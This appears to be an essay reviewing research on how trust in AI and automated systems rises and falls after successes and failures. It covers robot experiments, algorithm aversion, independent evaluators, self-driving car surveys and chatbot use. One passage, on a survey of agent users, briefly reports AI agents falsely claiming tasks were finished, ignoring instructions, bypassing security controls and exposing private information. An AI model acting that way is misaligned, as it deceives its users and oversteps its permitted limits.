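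Officials and companies had an interest in calming people down, so some doubt was to be expected, but that interest doesn't justify doubting everything they said. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in its own network fix when hackers would have been a better excuse, so that part of its account deserves belief. Its statement that AI was not involved deserves less belief, because Microsoft sells AI tools and its AI assistant, Copilot, was among the services that failed. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also blamed an internal cause for the NSA's outage, saying that some systems had not restarted properly after security patches were installed.

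Official statements were also inconsistent. Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack (Tangermann, 2026, *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing*). But he also told Fox News he believed superintelligence was behind the failures (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*). Someone who heard both statements had good reason to doubt official explanations, even without any general preference for bad news.

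Some of the people spreading alarm had just as much to gain. Wilkins (2026), in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day*, describes an anonymous cryptocurrency account that predicted a shutdown of the global internet and banking system on November 17, which did not happen. It said people would find their bank accounts empty and urged them to hold cryptocurrency on an offline device. Anyone who already owned cryptocurrency would profit if readers took the advice and bought some.

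Online alarm is a poor guide to what people believed. Suspected bots produced nearly a third of the conspiratorial chatter about the outages, according to research reported in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026). The Rasmussen poll is a better guide, and 54% of voters in it did not say they believed in a coordinated attack. There is no comparable poll about good news from equally self-interested sources. The episode is evidence that many people reject official reassurance, but not that they will believe any bad news they hear.

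People who suspected that AI was involved in the outages were partly right. Clayton said that the NSA had been patching flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language that powers websites around the world. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites reports that experts blamed most of the failures on fixes for flaws that AI had found. The companies' own explanations don't confirm this. JPMorgan Chase described a software bug, and Microsoft did not explain what its network fix was for.

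### What makes good news credible

A developer's reassurance is weak evidence of safety if the developer would have said the same about an unsafe system. In the earlier example, the developer admitted a fault in 40% of unsafe cases, and its reassurances justified 60% confidence. If it admitted a fault in 90% of unsafe cases, its reassurances would justify 90% confidence. Outsiders can also make good news more credible if they would have found a fault and either published it or acted on it.

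The local board, which ranked highest among Slovic's good-news items, fits this description. It consisted of citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant if they believed it was unsafe, and 38.4% of the students rated its effect on their trust at 6 or 7. If the plant stays open under such a board, that is evidence of safety, because people whose own health is at stake could have closed it.

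But the legal power may matter less than the presence of outsiders. In Eiser and White's chart of the 26 good items, a local advisory board came third, a government inspector at the plant came sixth, and five years without problems came 14th. These rankings measure the weight of each item, and a real plant would also have to convince people that the board was independent.

AI companies have recently started to give outsiders a closer view of their work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". Each works within an agreed scope and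 publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Both arrangements resemble the inspector more than the board with power to close the plant, because the outsiders can look and publish but the company still decides whether to release a model. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does.

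An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access to the system. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in 80% of unsafe systems and wrongly reports one in 10% of safe systems, and 90% of its adverse reports reach the public. Someone who starts with even odds and hears of no fault should then be about 76% confident that the system is safe. If the company could suppress reports so that only half of the adverse ones reached the public, that figure would fall to 61%, barely higher than the confidence justified by the developer's own word in the earlier example.

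Redactions and delays do less damage than suppression, but how much damage they do depends on how they are used. A report can leave out a trade secret without affecting its verdict, but if it leaves out the description of a fault, readers may be unable to judge how serious the fault is. A delay that lasts until after the release can matter more than a redaction, because people will have started using the system without the warning. The evaluators also depend on the companies for continued access, which gives them some reason to soften their conclusions. A clean report from them would be more convincing if they had previously published findings that embarrassed the company and still kept their access.

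An experiment could test whether people would react to these evaluators as Slovic's students reacted to the board. Everyone would read the same clean safety report, attributed to the developer, to an evaluator the developer had invited, or to a body that could block the release. Researchers would need to measure belief in the report separately from trust in the system. They should also record participants' attitudes to AI beforehand, because the food additive experiments suggest that the people most opposed to AI would be the least likely to believe a clean report.

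## How people change their trust in a machine after it succeeds or fails

Experiments in which people watch a machine perform a task, such as a robot trying to pick up a bottle, let them see the result themselves, so they do not have to decide whether to believe it, as they would with a safety report. These experiments also make good and bad events easier to match, because the machine can either succeed or fail at the same task.

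### Watching a robot succeed and fail

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues had 30 students at Virginia Tech work with a four-legged robot fitted with an arm, a screen and a speaker. In one task the robot fetched foam bricks for a small wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task it first succeeded and showed a happy face. Then it failed, showed a sad face and played an apology that asked for a second chance. After each event, the students answered 14 questions about trust, which gave a score from 0 to 100.

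In the delivery task, average trust was 65.3 before the students saw the robot do anything. It rose to 76.5 after the success, fell to 57.0 after the failure and returned to 65.6 after the apology. Trust fell 1.7 times as much after the failure as it had risen after the success. That is close to the ratio in Slovic's data, although these students were reacting to something that had just happened to them. In the counting task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 after the failure and rose to 61.8 after the apology.

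The ratio is rough because the failure came when trust was at its highest, so there was more to lose, and because the score after the success includes any trust the happy face added. It may be fairer to say that one success and one failure together left trust 8.3 points below where it began, when they would have cancelled out if they had counted equally.

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) preregistered their main predictions and showed 326 online participants videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin flip and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. Together, these gave a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The score measures belief about the robot's reliability more than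 trust, but the money gave participants a reason to bet on what they really believed.

Each of 11 groups of about 30 people watched a different first video. In the table, the first column of numbers shows how the score changed when the robot simply failed, and the second shows how it changed when the robot failed and then completed the task in the same video.

| What the robot did first | Failure only | Failure, then success |
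|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

Succeeding at the first attempt raised trust in the robot by 1.31 points. Failing to grip the bottle lowered trust by 2.6 times that amount, while putting the thermos in the bin did not lower it. Among all the people who saw only a failure, trust fell by an average of 1.64 points, or 1.25 times the gain from a success. The evidence that the kinds of failure differ in their effect is weak, because the result missed the researchers' threshold once they corrected for running several tests. Part of the difference also comes from misunderstanding, since 42% of the people who saw the thermos go into the bin thought the robot had done its job.

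Still, the order is odd given the harm each failure does. A robot that can't grip a bottle leaves the room as it was, but one that throws away a thermos loses something its owner wanted to keep. Participants seem to have reacted to what they learned from each failure about the robot's physical skill. One who saw the stapler video wrote that they believed in the robot's abilities but weren't sure it would pick up the right item. Judging physical skill may be good enough for a bet about a bottle, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to leave the robot alone in a kitchen.

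### Apologies and later successes

Everyone in the betting study then watched two videos of the robot succeeding. By the end, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, and every group rated it higher than before the first video, although it had not apologised or explained anything. People whose first video had ended in failure finished at 3.88 on average and the others at 4.58, so the failure still had some effect. Some difference is reasonable, since the first group had seen two successes and the second three.

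This recovery took only a few minutes, which counts against the claim that lost trust always returns slowly. But participants could not stop using the machine after it failed, whereas users of a real product can. Violette and colleagues also warn that another failure might undo the recovery.

After the apology in the construction study, students regained 44% of their lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. It is hard to say how much of this recovery came from the apology, because every student received one. Some trust might have returned anyway as the annoyance wore off.

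The separate questions are more informative than the total. In the delivery task, ratings of the robot's warmth, such as how friendly and pleasant it was, rose to the high 70s after the apology, higher than at the start. Ratings of its competence had fallen to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. The students were right to rate the two differently, because a sad face is not evidence that the robot will bring the brick next time. If the apology had fully restored their confidence in its competence, their trust would have been worse calibrated than before.

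Apologies may also become less effective when failures repeat. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* reports that Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises, and found that none fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three violations. The betting study suggests a simpler remedy for developers, which is to fix the fault and give people a low-risk way to see that the system now works.

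### When people learn more from successes

If people had a fixed bias towards negative events, they would learn more from a machine's errors than from its correct answers, whatever the machine was like. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) report a relevant experiment with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and the AI's confidence as a percentage. They guessed whether the answer was right and found out immediately.

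In fact there were equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time in every group. Its stated confidence was too high for one group, too low for another, and not shifted either way for a third. For the fourth group, the AI was *less* likely to be right when its confidence was higher.

The researchers fitted a learning model to the guesses. It includes a baseline trust for each person, which is their readiness to believe the AI whatever confidence it reports, and a learning rate, which is how far that trust moves for a given amount of surprise. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers. The two rates were closer to each other in the other two groups.

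People learned most from whichever outcome corrected their first impression. At the start, they believed that an AI reporting 50% confidence would be right about 65% of the time. By the end, that figure was about 13% for people with the overconfident AI and 92% for people with the underconfident one.

This is hard to reconcile with a bias of fixed size. Such a bias would have made people in both groups learn more from errors, but people with the underconfident AI learned more than three times as much from its correct answers as from its errors. A weaker bias could still add a little to the effect of every error, but there is no sign of one in these results, because the group with the underconfident AI favoured correct answers more strongly than the other group favoured errors.

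The experiment's main weakness is that the AI's errors did participants no harm. They earned a cent for each correct guess about whether the AI would be right, so predicting an error paid as much as predicting a correct answer. The experiment is good evidence that people *can* treat errors as plain information, but it didn't test whether they still do so when an error wastes an afternoon of their work. The learning rates are also estimates from a model that matched only 75% of individual guesses.

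If the result carries over to chatbots, trust should depend on how an answer is worded as well as whether it is right. A wrong answer given with great confidence should reduce trust more than the same answer given with a warning, so a developer could limit the trust lost to errors by making the system's stated confidence more accurate.

### Algorithm aversion

Robots and algorithms may also face a harsher standard than people do. The best-known evidence is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 predictions from a statistical model next to the true results. Others made 15 predictions of their own and saw how accurate they were, and other groups did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or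 their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They compare this to a driver who forgives themselves for choosing a bad route but stops relying on a GPS that chooses the same one.

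Another possible explanation is disappointment. People who had not seen the model perform knew it only from a description of it as sophisticated and built by thoughtful analysts. Predictions about students' careers are often far off, so seeing the model's record would disappoint anyone who had expected near-perfection, even if they gave errors no extra weight. People may also prefer their own judgment, but that can't be the full explanation, because the researchers found the same effect in a study where the human forecaster was a stranger.

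Researchers now also use "algorithm aversion" to mean a general preference for humans, even when the algorithm has not made a mistake. Evidence for this general preference is mixed. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they saw it as more capable than humans and thought the task did not need a personal touch. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined results from more than 119,000 people and found a small but decreasing reluctance to accept AI.

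Both meta-analyses are about whether people prefer or accept AI in general, so neither settles how people react to errors. Growing acceptance could make errors more damaging to trust if it means that people expect more.

In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) gave 1,199 people written scenarios in which either a person or an algorithm made the same mistakes. In one scenario, the person or algorithm failed to identify 16 of 30 college applicants who would never graduate. In the other, they missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. The scenarios also stated whether people or algorithms usually did the job. The table shows how many participants still recommended the person or algorithm for future use.

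| Scenario | Usual method | Person who erred | Algorithm that erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | People | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithms | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | People | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithms | 7% | 31% |

Much of the apparent aversion to algorithms therefore seems to be aversion to new methods that fail. But even when algorithms were the usual method in admissions, participants judged an algorithm's errors somewhat more harshly than a person's identical errors, rating them 4.91 and 4.60 respectively for seriousness and concern on a six-point scale.

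Favouring the usual method may not be a bias, either. In the scenarios, it had been in place for ten years, most comparable organisations used it and the system depended on it. One bad test is a smaller part of the evidence about a method with ten years of service than about a new one. Replacing something that the whole system depends on also costs money. If real users reason the same way, they should become more forgiving of AI in jobs where it has become the normal tool, such as programming, and remain harsh where it is still new.

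Trust also depends on how obvious a mistake is. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman) reports four experiments on blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise. Participants were less willing to rely on an algorithm after a blatant mistake than after one that was equally wrong but harder to spot. This held for a predictive model in an estimation task and for a language model in a reasoning task. In both cases, participants were similarly reluctant to rely on another person who had made a blatant mistake.

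The result weakens the idea that people are especially intolerant of machines. It also suggests why users may misjudge language models. If a colleague gets an easy question wrong, you can reasonably expect them to get harder ones wrong too. That inference is less safe with a language model, which may get an easy question wrong and still answer hard ones correctly. A user who judges a chatbot by its mistakes on easy questions could trust it too little on hard questions that it handles well.

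Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. One approach the researchers consider promising is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. This would probably increase reliance on bad algorithms as well as good ones, which is different from improving calibration.

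### Errors that someone catches in time

Many AI systems include checks meant to catch mistakes before they do any harm. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied whether a mistake still reduces trust when a check catches it, and whether the check itself builds any trust. Their 157 participants played students planning their courses in a simulated chat with a human adviser.

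In half of the conditions, the adviser overlooked that one of the chosen courses was invalid, but the error never reached the final schedule. Depending on the condition, the adviser caught it using a rule book, an AI assistant found it when the adviser asked for a check, or an AI monitor flagged it automatically.

Participants rated the adviser as less trustworthy after an error, even when it had been corrected. Without any AI, the average rating was 64 out of 100 after a corrected error and 85 when there had been no error. When the adviser had asked the AI for a check, the ratings were 67 and 83. The drop was smallest with automatic monitoring, but the differences between the three arrangements could easily have been due to chance. Participants did not trust the AI significantly more when it had caught an error than when there had been no error to catch.

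The adviser lost trust after failing and the AI gained none after succeeding, but this isn't clear evidence of an asymmetry because the experiment doesn't compare a loss and a gain for the same party. The AI also made no mistakes in any condition. Participants may have assumed from the start that it worked, in which case catching an error only confirmed what they expected. Only 109 of them saw an AI at all, so the study could easily have missed a small gain in trust.

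The adviser's loss of trust is more surprising given the betting study, where a robot that failed and then succeeded ended up as trusted as one that succeeded at once. One difference is that anyone could see whether the bottle was in the bin, while the students had no way to check their schedules, and an adviser who had overlooked one rule could have overlooked others. If that explains the results, visible corrections will protect trust more in products whose results users can check, such as a program they can run, than in medical or legal advice.

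### Users who have lived through a failure

The experiments so far lasted between a few minutes and two hours. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, and people who use them at work have had much longer to react to failures. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, most of whom used agents very often. Each participant read scenarios about five kinds of failure, such as ignoring an instruction or falsely reporting that a task was finished. For each kind, they said whether they had experienced it, how serious it was and how likely they would be to delegate again.

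People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. They were also more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 points. One participant had discarded all of an agent's changes and redone the work by hand, but called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to use an agent again.

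Experienced users may be calmer because they have found ways to cope. They described writing clearer instructions and checking the agent's work more often. If so, they kept relying on the agent but put more limited trust in it, which is a sensible response to a useful but flawed tool.

However, the researchers recruited people who already used agents a lot. This is a serious problem for the comparison because anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure was unlikely to be in the sample. The survey also measured what people intended to do, not what they did. Few of the people who rated the worst failures had experienced them directly, only 5 of 17 for the bypassing of security controls and 1 of 14 for the exposure of private information.

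Even so, the result is another reason for caution about surveys like Slovic's, in which people imagine a failure. Mittal and colleagues connect the result to an older finding that people give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience. If the connection holds, answers about imaginary failures will tend to exaggerate how much trust regular users lose.

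### Early, late and repeated failures

None of these studies with people varied when the failures happened. The construction robot always failed after a success, and the robot in the betting study always failed before its later successes. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) did vary the timing, but with language models in place of people.

Four agents played a series of games in which they had to escape from a room by entering a password with four parts. Each agent knew the puzzle for one part. An agent could pay a coin to check another part, and it kept its remaining coins if it escaped. If an agent entered a wrong password, it died. If nobody entered a password in a round, the game eliminated an agent at random. Three agents ran on the model Chen was testing, and the fourth followed a script that controlled when it made mistakes.

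Checking costs money and an unchecked mistake can be fatal, so Chen treats a drop in checking as a measure of trust. Some models check more than others by default, so Chen compares each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games. This defines trust by behaviour and implies nothing about what goes on inside the models. The table gives the average number of checks per game, excluding games in which the scripted teammate was wrong.

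| Model | No memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

A clean record reduced checking by roughly 60–85% in the first four models, and by much less in the two smaller ones. Chen reports that checking fell within a few games when the teammate was reliable. When the teammate was wrong in the first game, checking fell only gradually, and for most models it did not fall as far within the 11 games. Sonnet was an exception, on average checking no more after an early failure than with a clean record.

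Chen also compared two failures in a row, in games 1 and 2, with two failures spread apart, in games 1 and 5. In the two Claude models, the adjacent failures had a more lasting effect on where the agents aimed their checks. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the faulty teammate's puzzle after adjacent failures and 24% after spread ones, while Opus aimed 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed (2.13 and 2.11 for Sonnet, 2.23 and 2.27 for Opus), so adjacent failures did not make these models more cautious overall.

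Chen suggests that people connect two failures in a row into a story about an unreliable teammate, but don't do this with two separate failures. The teammate's success rate may explain some of the difference. After two failures at the start, the teammate has been wrong in every game, but after the second of the spread failures it has been right in three games out of five. The averages for the spread schedule also include the three games between the failures, when the teammate had been wrong only once.

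The effect of a good record on trust after a failure varied by model. Chen compared failures in games 1 and 2 with failures in games 4 and 5, after three correct games. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at a teammate that had failed after a good record and 55% at one that had failed at the start, so the good record seems to have helped. Failing after a good record did more lasting damage than failing at the start with GPT-5.1 (92% and 82% of checks), and the difference was larger with Gemini 3.1 Pro (43% and 21%).

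Both reactions make some sense. Three correct games are evidence that the teammate is usually reliable, but a teammate that starts failing after a good run may have changed, which would make its old record weaker evidence. There were only ten runs for each schedule with failures and five with a clean record, so the differences between models could shrink or reverse with more data. The resemblance to human trust is also only weak evidence that the asymmetry is universal, because developers train language models on human writing, including a great deal about betrayal and second chances.

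Too little trust hurt performance in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reduced its checking and earned the fewest coins under every schedule. In the games with failures, 99% of its agents' deaths happened because nobody had entered a password, and 1% because the password was wrong. The rules make this likely because every round of delay carries a penalty. In work where a delay does little harm and an undetected error could kill someone, an agent that keeps checking a reliable colleague may be the better choice.

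## What real incidents have done to public trust and to use

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The American Automobile Association (AAA) had surveyed US drivers about self-driving cars in December 2017 and did so again in April 2018. The two surveys come close to a before-and-after measurement of how the public reacts when an AI system kills someone.

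### Before and after the Uber crash

In early 2017, 78% of drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. By December this had fallen to 63% (Korosec, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars*, 2018). In April 2018, after the crash, it was back up to 73%, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). The December survey reached 1,004 adults. If the April survey was about as large, sampling error could explain a difference of four or five points, but not ten.

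Opinion improved by 15 points over most of a year, then lost ten of them in about four months. This fits Slovic's view that trust falls faster than it grows, but trust was far from being destroyed in an instant. Claims Journal's *Robot Ride Fears Escalate Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths* (2018) described the earlier gains as nearly erased, although a third of them remained.

The Uber crash may not have caused the whole rise. Claims Journal mentions a second death that March, involving a Tesla running on Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. No single piece of good news explains the improvement during 2017, so there is no good event to compare with the crash. The surveys show how quickly opinion moved in each direction, but they can't show that a bad event has more effect than an equally good one.

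Younger drivers changed their minds most. Among millennials, fear fell from 73% to 49% during 2017, then rose to 64% after the crash, the largest increase of any generation. Hardly any of them can have ridden in a self-driving car by then, so their earlier optimism rested on little more than what they had heard, and new reports could easily reverse it. (They also had more room to become afraid than older drivers, most of whom already were.)

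Another pair of AAA's figures is only partly comparable. In the December survey, 46% said they would feel less safe sharing the road with a self-driving vehicle. In April, 63% said so, but the question now specified that they were walking or riding a bicycle. Some of the 17-point difference must come from this change, because people would feel more exposed on foot than in a car, and the new wording put them in the position of the pedestrian who had just died.

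### Whether the fear faded

A year after the crash, 71% of drivers were still afraid, which Insurance Journal called virtually unchanged. By 2021 the figure was 54%, lower than before the crash. Despite this drop, the other answers make it doubtful that the public got over the crash within three years.

The table combines AAA's 2018 release with later reports on AAA's surveys from Kelley Blue Book, a car valuation company; Automotive Fleet (*Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*); and Kothari (2025, *Americans Are Still Afraid Of Robotaxis*). The unsure shares for 2021 and 2022 are 100% minus the shares for the other two answers.

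| Survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust | Afraid, leaving out the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 73% | 7% | 20% | 78% |
| 2021 | 54% | 32% | 14% | 79% |
| 2022 | 55% | 30% | 15% | 79% |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% | 88% |
| 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% | 82% |

Between 2018 and 2021, the share of drivers who feared self-driving cars fell by 19 points, but the share who would trust one also fell, and only the unsure group grew. Among drivers who gave a definite answer, fear was as common in 2021 and 2022 as it had been a month after the crash.

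Some of the "unsure" answers may come from a change in survey method. AAA phoned randomly selected numbers for its December 2017 survey, but its 2025 survey used a panel of households, according to Kelley Blue Book. People who would pick a side when an interviewer is waiting may choose "unsure" when they see it listed as an option. If that happened, fear fell less after 2019 than the surveys suggest. If it didn't, many people moved from fear to doubt, which is some recovery but not a return of trust. We can't tell from AAA's figures which explanation is right.

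Later changes don't follow the worst crashes closely either. Fear rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, a bigger jump than in 2018, although no crash in the preceding year was as notorious as Uber's. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and AAA's next survey found fear slightly lower, at 66%. Changes this small may mean nothing, since the 2025 survey had a margin of error of 4.4 points, and the margin for the difference between two surveys of that size is about six. Annual surveys can also miss a reaction that fades within months. Still, the lack of a visible effect from the Cruise crash in AAA's figures counts against treating 2018 as proof that a severe failure destroys public trust.

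### Familiar technology and unfamiliar technology

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports a second series of surveys, whose trends are easier to interpret because the questions stayed the same. Each year, about 2,000 people watched a video explaining the levels of vehicle automation, and those with a licence and some understanding of the levels gave their opinions. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed but the driver remains in charge. At Level 4, the car drives itself under some conditions, and at Level 5, anywhere.

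Between 2019 and 2025, trust in Level 2 cars to prevent crashes rose, while trust in Level 4 and 5 cars fell. In 2025, 81% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a Level 5 car might malfunction, compared with 47% for Level 2.

The researchers suggest that news coverage contributed to the doubts about full automation. Their examples include robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses or through active police scenes. However, the survey didn't ask what coverage people had seen. Bad publicity also cannot be the whole explanation, because Level 2 systems, including the Autopilot system the Tesla was using in March 2018, have been in the news for fatal crashes too.

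Most newer cars have Level 2 driver-assistance features, so drivers can compare what they read with their own uneventful journeys. AAA's 2019 survey, as Insurance Journal reports it, found that people who used driver-assistance technology were 68% more likely to trust partly automated cars. Some of them surely bought the technology because they already trusted it, but the result still fits the laboratory finding that trust recovers when people see the machine succeed. A driver whose car has steered itself safely for a year may also come to trust it too much, and the AAA Foundation notes that some drivers do other things while a Level 2 system is on.

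In the surveys, 316 drivers happened to name their preferred level of automation twice, first in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. At first, 107 of them preferred Level 4 or 5. By the second survey, 54 of those had moved to a lower level and 27 other drivers had moved up to Level 4 or 5, leaving 80. Comparing the same drivers' answers gives better evidence of people changing their minds than comparing different samples.

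This isn't evidence that an incident changed the drivers' preferences, though. They were five years older by then, and older drivers prefer less automation. These drivers may also be unusual, since the full surveys found no significant trend in the share of drivers who preferred Levels 4 and 5.

### Riding without trusting

Few Americans can weigh news about driverless cars against their own experience of riding in one. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, only 5% had ridden in one, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable doing so (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Of the people who had already taken such a ride, 40% felt very or extremely comfortable with the idea, but only 5% of everyone else did.

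Riding in a robotaxi may well reassure people, but the least nervous people are also the most likely to book a ride. Comparing places partly avoids this problem, because few people choose where to live based on whether robotaxis operate there. InsideEVs reports that about 30% of parents in areas served by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% in cities without Waymo. But Waymo chooses its cities, and may choose ones where people already like new technology.

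Living near robotaxis does not convince most people that the cars are safe. The University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, between February and May 2026. According to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. They gave this rating despite Waymo's own finding that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The USC researchers couldn't tell whether residents doubted the technology or the other drivers on the road.

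The same residents were more likely to rate driverless cars safe or very safe from harassment and crime (23%) than Uber or Lyft cars with drivers (17%). Among women the figures were 21% and 13%. People can trust a robotaxi more than a human driver in one way and less in another, so their answer to a general question about trust depends on which danger comes to mind. A woman travelling alone at night could care more about the absence of a driver than about a crash she read about.

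Many people are also prepared to use a technology they wouldn't say they trust. In AAA's 2025 survey, 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, but only 53% said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. At least a third of drivers therefore neither expressed trust nor ruled out a ride. Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025) used a different question and found a similar result, with 56% of adults saying they were not very likely or not at all likely to try a self-driving taxi.

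Attitudes toward a service and intentions to use it can even move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impressions of Waymo declined in 2026 while more of them considered using it. Both changes could happen when a service opens in a new city, because some residents who had never thought about it become possible customers while others decide they dislike it. Someone may also think less of Waymo after a negative news story and still ride home in one because it is cheaper or nearer than the alternative.

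More Americans now expect driverless cars to become common soon, but fewer consider them the safest option. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 31% expected driverless cars to be common within five years, up from 19% in 2018, according to James in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*. Over the same period, the share who thought fully driverless cars were the safest option on the roads fell from 18% to 13%.

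### What growth in use can show

InsideEVs reports that Waymo provides nearly half a million paid rides a week. That makes it unlikely that every publicised failure drives customers away, but it doesn't show that failures have had no effect on use. The company has been adding cities, which would raise the number of rides even if some existing customers left. Use might have grown faster without its recent failures.

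Total rides also depend on what the company offers. If it stops serving certain roads, people cannot take those trips however much they trust the cars. A better test would follow the same customers before and after an incident, and compare the city where it happened with similar cities where the service had not changed. Researchers would also need to count cancelled accounts and weeks without a ride, because a few enthusiastic customers can keep total rides up even as many occasional ones leave.

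Surveys are a poor substitute for such records. Gallup found that 10% of adults had ridden in a driverless car by October 2025, but Pew found 5% in February 2026. Batur and Pendyala, who surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, found about 7%. The share who have *ever* ridden in one can hardly have halved in four months. Some respondents may count rides in cars with driver assistance, or the samples may include different shares of city dwellers. Researchers who compare a survey from before a crash with a different survey from after it could mistake this kind of disagreement for the effect of the crash.

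### Chatbots

The gap between attitudes and use is at least as wide for chatbots. The same Pew survey that found 5% of adults had ridden in a driverless car found that 49% of adults used chatbots. Quinnipiac's polls found that trust in AI barely changed between April 2025 and March 2026, while the use of AI for research grew. During that year, families were suing AI companies over the deaths of young users.

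The lawsuits are unlikely to have caused a large, lasting fall in trust or use across the whole population, but smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed. Parents might have stopped their children from using chatbots while office workers used them more, and trust could have fallen after a lawsuit and recovered before the next poll. The polls also asked about AI in general, so they could have missed a loss of trust in one company.

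Chatbot use may fall less after an incident than robotaxi use, because people can try a chatbot for free on questions where a wrong answer does no harm, and many do so every day. A report about a teenager's death might persuade them that chatbots are dangerous for vulnerable people without changing their view that the chatbot is good at rewriting emails, and they could be right about both. But if they later use it for company when they are depressed, their experience with emails is no evidence that it is safe for that.

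### When one failure damages trust in others

An Uber car killed the pedestrian in Tempe, but AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, so the rise in fear also applied to companies that had no part in the crash. One was Waymo, which began offering rides to hundreds of customers in the suburbs of Phoenix, the same metropolitan area, that December.

AAA did not ask about Uber and its rivals separately, so its surveys cannot show how much the crash damaged trust in each company. Investors, at least, did not judge the whole industry by the crash. Insurance Journal notes that Honda and SoftBank put a combined $5 billion into Cruise, a rival, in 2018. The investment reflects the profits they expected more than public trust, and a large deal may take months to negotiate, but Cruise was still able to raise the money in the year of the crash.

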